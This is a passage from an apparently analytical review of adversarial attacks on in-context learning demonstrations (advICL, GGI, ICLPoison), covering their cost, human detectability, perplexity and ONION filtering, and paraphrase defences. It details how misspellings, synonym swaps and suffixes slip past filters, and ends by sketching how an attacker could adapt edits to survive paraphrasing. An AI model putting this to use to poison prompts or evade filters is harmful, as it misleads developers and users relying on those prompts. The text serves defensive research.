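- **A fixed number of queries.** Otherwise a longer prompt automatically buys a longer search.
- **The same test inputs throughout.** Counting only inputs that the model labels correctly at every N would stop changes in clean accuracy from moving the ASR.
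- **Nested prompts.** The 16-shot prompt should contain the eight demonstrations of the 8-shot prompt, so that a lucky draw doesn't look like an effect of length.
- **Random edits.** The same number of random misspellings, in the same demonstrations, would show how much of any change comes from the search.

If advICL's attack success rate stopped rising with N once the number of edits and queries was held fixed, the published rise would be due to the attacker having more of them. If accuracy under attack still fell as N grew, longer prompts would themselves be more fragile. Varying the number of altered demonstrations, m, at a fixed N would show whether altering one is enough. Repeating this at several values of N would separate the effect of the number altered from the effect of their share of all demonstrations.

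Such tests are scarce partly because they take so much computing time. Yu and colleagues report that attacks on 16 demonstrations usually took five hours or more, at least twice as long as most of their other attacks. For advICL, both the number of queries and the length of each prompt grow with the number of words in the demonstrations. The total computation therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of demonstrations, unless the attacker reuses work between queries. At that rate, an attack that takes five hours with 16 demonstrations would take about 80 hours with 64.

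The results with searched edits therefore stop at 16 demonstrations, on a model from 2023. In 2026, Qiu and colleagues replaced 32 demonstrations with sentiment-reversed reviews, but they didn't use a search to choose the reviews, and a result at one length is little evidence of a trend. Current models accept prompts with hundreds of demonstrations, and results at 2 to 16 shots are a poor basis for predicting the attack's effect at that length. Attack accuracy could keep falling slowly or level off, as it does after eight shots in Yu and colleagues' results when the two doubtful datasets are excluded.

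## Can people or filters notice the altered demonstrations?

An attack is of little use if whoever maintains the prompt notices a misspelling such as "fnuny" and corrects it. Among the main papers, only the one on advICL, by Wang and colleagues, had people rate its altered demonstrations. The papers on GGI and ICLPoison rely mostly on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is.

### What the annotators judged

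Wang and colleagues took 100 successful attacks on LLaMA-7B for each dataset and prompt length. Annotators checked each attack for coherent meaning, correct grammar and fluency. The share that met all three standards ranged from 88% to 96% and averaged about 91%.

The annotators also rated a version of the attack that requires only the prompt as a whole to stay similar to the original, whereas advICL requires this of each demonstration. On SST-2 with eight demonstrations, 74% of that version's cases passed, compared with 90% of advICL's. With 100 cases in each group, chance is unlikely to produce a gap that wide. The gap was 18 points even with a single demonstration, probably because the prompt also contains an instruction and a test input that never change, which makes the whole prompt more similar to the original than the demonstration is.

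A text can pass all three checks and still look altered. "A warm and very fnuny film" makes sense and reads easily, but a proofreader would notice the misspelling. Three of advICL's four edits usually produce a non-word, so if nine cases in ten passed, the annotators must have accepted most misspellings. Wang and colleagues don't report how many annotators they used, whether they saw the originals, or how clean demonstrations scored.

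In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people a mixture of original reviews and reviews altered by nine word-swap attacks, and asked whether a person had written each text or a computer had altered it. Participants suspected 60% of the altered texts and 21% of the originals. When told how many words had changed, they identified 52% of those words. They suspected about a quarter of the altered texts whose meaning they rated "very clear".

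The same people also labelled each text positive or negative. They gave the expected label to 89% of the originals but only 72% of the altered texts. For two of the nine attacks, the figure was 55%, close to guessing. Many of these "synonym" swaps had therefore changed the review's meaning.

These were attacks on ordinary test inputs, not on demonstrations, and the participants knew that some texts were fakes. Someone checking a real dataset would have a harder job. If 100 of 1,000 stored examples were altered and a checker performed exactly as well as the participants, the checker would flag 60 altered texts and 193 clean ones, so three out of four flagged texts would be clean. Dyrmishi and colleagues left out misspellings because people detect them easily and spelling checkers can often reverse them, which suggests that advICL's misspellings would be easier to find than its word swaps.

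He and colleagues ran no such study of ICLPoison. They print examples of altered texts and describe the synonym and character edits as subtle, but some are not. In one message from the Emo dataset, "questions" became "qursion" and "are you married" became "are you marry". A reader would notice these errors without seeing the original, but might blame the writer because Twitter messages are often untidy.

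### How perplexity works

For a text of n tokens, the calculation uses the probability that a language model gives each token, based on the tokens before it:

```
score      = −(1/n) × [ log p(token 1) + … + log p(token n) ]
perplexity = exp(score)
```

The probabilities below are invented. The tokenizer splits the misspelled word into two pieces.

| Text | Probability of each token | Score | Perplexity |
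|---|---|---|---|
| a very funny film | 0.1, 0.05, 0.2, 0.5 | 1.90 | 6.7 |
| a very fnuny film | 0.1, 0.05, 0.0005, 0.01, 0.3 | 3.74 | 42 |
| a very funny film NULL | 0.1, 0.05, 0.2, 0.5, 0.00001 | 3.82 | 46 |

One odd word can raise the perplexity of a four-word text about sixfold. A filter rejects texts whose perplexity exceeds a threshold, which the operator has to set high enough to avoid rejecting too many clean texts.

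Some papers use "perplexity" for the average negative log-likelihood per token, and others use it for the exponential of that average. He and colleagues report the value before the exponential, so their 5.48 for a clean SST-2 review corresponds to about 240 under the second definition.

He and colleagues report only averages, not how many altered texts a filter would catch. Their figures do allow an estimate. Each average comes with a spread, which they call a standard error but which is too large to be one for a whole dataset, so it is probably the standard deviation between texts. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that wrongly rejects 5% of clean texts would catch roughly these shares of ICLPoison's edits, scored with Llama2-7B:

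| Text | SST-2 score | SST-2 caught | AG's News score | AG's News caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5.48 | 5% | 2.37 | 5% |
| Synonyms | 6.66 | 16% | 3.12 | 60% |
| Characters | 7.45 | 54% | 3.84 | 94% |
| Suffix | 7.75 | 63% | 3.68 | 97% |

The filter should work much better on news than on film reviews. News articles are long and conventional, so their clean scores lie close together and an altered article stands out. Short reviews vary so much that many altered ones score within the normal range. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applied a rule to system prompts that no clean text may be rejected. An operator who applied the same rule to reviews would have to set the threshold above the score of the highest-scoring clean review, and would catch even fewer altered ones.

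Synonym edits are the hardest to catch because they leave real words in a plausible order. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports an extreme case of the same difficulty with poisoned reasoning texts. A filtering threshold that removed 15% of the poisoned texts also removed 18% of the clean ones, which is worse than removing texts at random.

### Two papers disagree about suffixes

Zhou and colleagues find that GGI's suffixes hardly raise perplexity, whereas misspellings raise it a lot, and they conclude that GGI is stealthy. He and colleagues, however, find that suffixes generally have the highest perplexity and synonyms the lowest. The two papers differ in at least three ways that could explain the conflicting results.

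**The text they scored.** He and colleagues scored the altered texts, while Zhou and colleagues scored 100 entire prompts with four demonstrations each. In a whole prompt, the instruction, the template and the unaltered words dilute the effect of a suffix. ICLPoison's figures allow a rough estimate of how much. Five added tokens raise the average score of an SST-2 review from 5.48 to 7.75. If the review itself has about 15 tokens, each added token contributes about 14.5. Suppose a four-shot prompt has 150 tokens with a clean score of 3, and each demonstration gains one token that is just as odd:

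```
(150 × 3 + 4 × 14.5) / 154 = 3.3
```

The score rises by 0.3, compared with 2.3 for the single review. The suffix tokens are equally strange in both cases, and the increase is smaller only because the denominator is larger.

The figures for advICL fit this explanation. With eight SST-2 demonstrations, perplexity rose from 10.2 to 16.5, which is an increase of about 0.5 on He and colleagues' scale, a quarter of what they found for character edits. Wang and colleagues write that they scored individual sentences, but the clean value falls from 46.8 with one demonstration to 10.2 with eight. A review scored on its own shouldn't become more predictable because the prompt has more reviews in it, so they may have scored the demonstrations together. (With one demonstration, the altered SST-2 text even had a lower perplexity than the clean text, 36.7 against 46.8. A few very odd originals could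 do that to an average of 100.)

GGI adds one or two tokens to a demonstration, and ICLPoison adds five. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many letters their misspelling baseline changed. If it misspelled several words per review, each of which splits into unlikely tokens, the misspellings would score higher than a single stray word simply because there are more of them. ICLPoison allows five edits of either kind, so its comparison is fairer.

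Which edit scores highest depends on the model, and Zhou and colleagues scored prompts only with LLaMA-13B. The claim that ICLPoison's suffixes score highest holds for Llama2-7B on four of five datasets, but across all six models and five datasets, suffixes score higher than character edits in 15 cases and lower in the other 15. Suffixes score higher on four of the five datasets with Pythia-2.8B, while character edits score higher on all five with Pythia-6.9B, a model from the same family. Only the synonyms' rank is fairly stable, with the lowest score of the three edits in 28 of the 30 cases.

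The main disagreement is about whether suffixes are hard to detect at all, since whether they look stranger than misspellings depends on the model. The answer probably depends most on which text is scored. Suffixes learned with gradients can be conspicuous. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) reports perplexities of about 6 to 320 for ordinary requests and mostly above 6,000 for requests with suffixes from GCG, a gradient-based search like GGI. GGI may look stealthy because it adds so little to a long prompt, and a developer could undo much of that advantage by scoring each demonstration separately. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) goes further by comparing the perplexity of two parts of the same text, since perplexity tends to be uneven within a poisoned text.

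### ONION, a filter for single words

ONION (Qi et al., 2020), a defence against backdoor attacks, looks for the odd word itself. It deletes one word at a time and measures how far the text's perplexity falls. In the invented example above, deleting "NULL" lowers perplexity from 46 to 6.7, so the filter would remove that word. The operator must choose a threshold above which a fall is suspicious. *Cordyceps* (2026), which adapts ONION to a different attack, takes the largest fall in each of 500 clean samples and sets the threshold so that 5% or 10% of those samples exceed it.

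Zhou and colleagues ran the ONION filter on GGI's four-shot prompts. The table gives accuracy on negative reviews, and its last column gives the share of lost accuracy that the filter recovered.

| Model and dataset | Clean | GGI | GGI with ONION | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, SST-2 | 81.4 | 19.0 | 67.4 | 78% |
| Vicuna-7B, Rotten Tomatoes | 80.5 | 6.7 | 60.6 | 73% |
| OPT-6.7B, SST-2 | 93.8 | 2.0 | 17.6 | 17% |
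| OPT-6.7B, Rotten Tomatoes | 93.1 | 0.0 | 34.1 | 37% |
| LLaMA-13B, SST-2 | 88.0 | 13.4 | 23.6 | 14% |
| LLaMA-13B, Rotten Tomatoes | 92.1 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, SST-2 | 91.6 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, Rotten Tomatoes | 95.7 | 33.8 | 27.0 | 0% |

The filter made things worse in the last row. GGI learns its suffixes separately for each model, so some may be much odder than others. Of the learned suffixes, "NULL" is easier to catch at the end of a review than "For". ONION might also have deleted useful words from the reviews. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many suffixes the filter removed, so a low recovery could mean that it missed them or that it removed them but damaged the rest of the text.

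The GGI paper argues from whole-prompt perplexities that a filter like ONION would have difficulty detecting the attack. That doesn't follow, because ONION tests words one at a time, so a long prompt doesn't hide altered words from it as it does from a whole-prompt measure. The Vicuna-7B results show that ONION can work, but it isn't dependable, given the LLaMA results.

Adding clean demonstrations, the defence described earlier, was more reliable when they came before the altered ones. In these eight settings, clean demonstrations recovered 40% to 86% of the lost accuracy when they came before the altered ones, compared with 0% to 63% when they came after.

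### What survives a rewrite

A developer can also skip detection and have another model rewrite every demonstration. He and colleagues asked GPT-4 to paraphrase ICLPoison's altered texts and then gave the results to Llama2-7B. The table shows its accuracy in percent before and after the rewrite:

| Demonstrations | SST-2 | Average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.6 → 83.1 | 72.3 → 71.6 |
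| Random labels | 82.1 → 85.4 | 57.9 → 59.1 |
| Synonyms | 18.5 → 52.1 | 16.1 → 40.4 |
| Characters | 26.8 → 60.2 | 21.9 → 50.0 |
| Suffix | 20.4 → 80.2 | 15.2 → 65.0 |

Rewriting lowers accuracy by 5.5 points on clean SST-2 reviews and by almost nothing on average, so the fair comparison for SST-2 after rewriting is 83.1%, not 88.6%. When demonstrations with adversarial suffixes are rewritten, accuracy comes within three points of 83.1%. The suffix leaves the original text intact, so a model rewriting a sentence that ends in "Anti Africa OH Min==" can leave out the ending. The suffix attack therefore depends on those exact tokens being in the prompt.

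Performance recovers only partly from character edits. GPT-4 can presumably read "bettnr" as "better", but in a short review with five damaged words it may have to guess, and a wrong guess puts a fluent but different word in the text. On SST-2, performance regained about 34 points with both character and synonym edits, and it ended higher with character edits only because it had started higher.

Synonym edits survive paraphrasing because they can alter a text's meaning. He and colleagues give this explanation, but they also write that synonyms keep the meaning intact, and the two explanations contradict each other. If the meaning were intact, a faithful paraphrase of the altered review would also be a paraphrase of the original, and accuracy should return to about 83%. GPT-4 paraphrases the altered text without access to the original, so it preserves changes in meaning such as "coarse oil"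 for "crude oil" and "West States" for "United States".

Judging by Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants, some of the rewritten reviews probably also have the wrong label. But false labels can't explain the whole loss in accuracy, since after the rewrite the model scored 85.4% with random labels and only 52.1% with synonym changes. The rest may come from odd subject matter or unusual words that GPT-4 carried over. He and colleagues print none of the rewritten texts, so readers can't check.

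ICLPoison's search did not account for paraphrasing, so it was also an easy test of that defence. An attacker who expected paraphrasing could paraphrase each candidate edit during the search and keep only those that still work. This would favour changes of meaning over stray tokens, and perplexity filters also catch changes of meaning least often.
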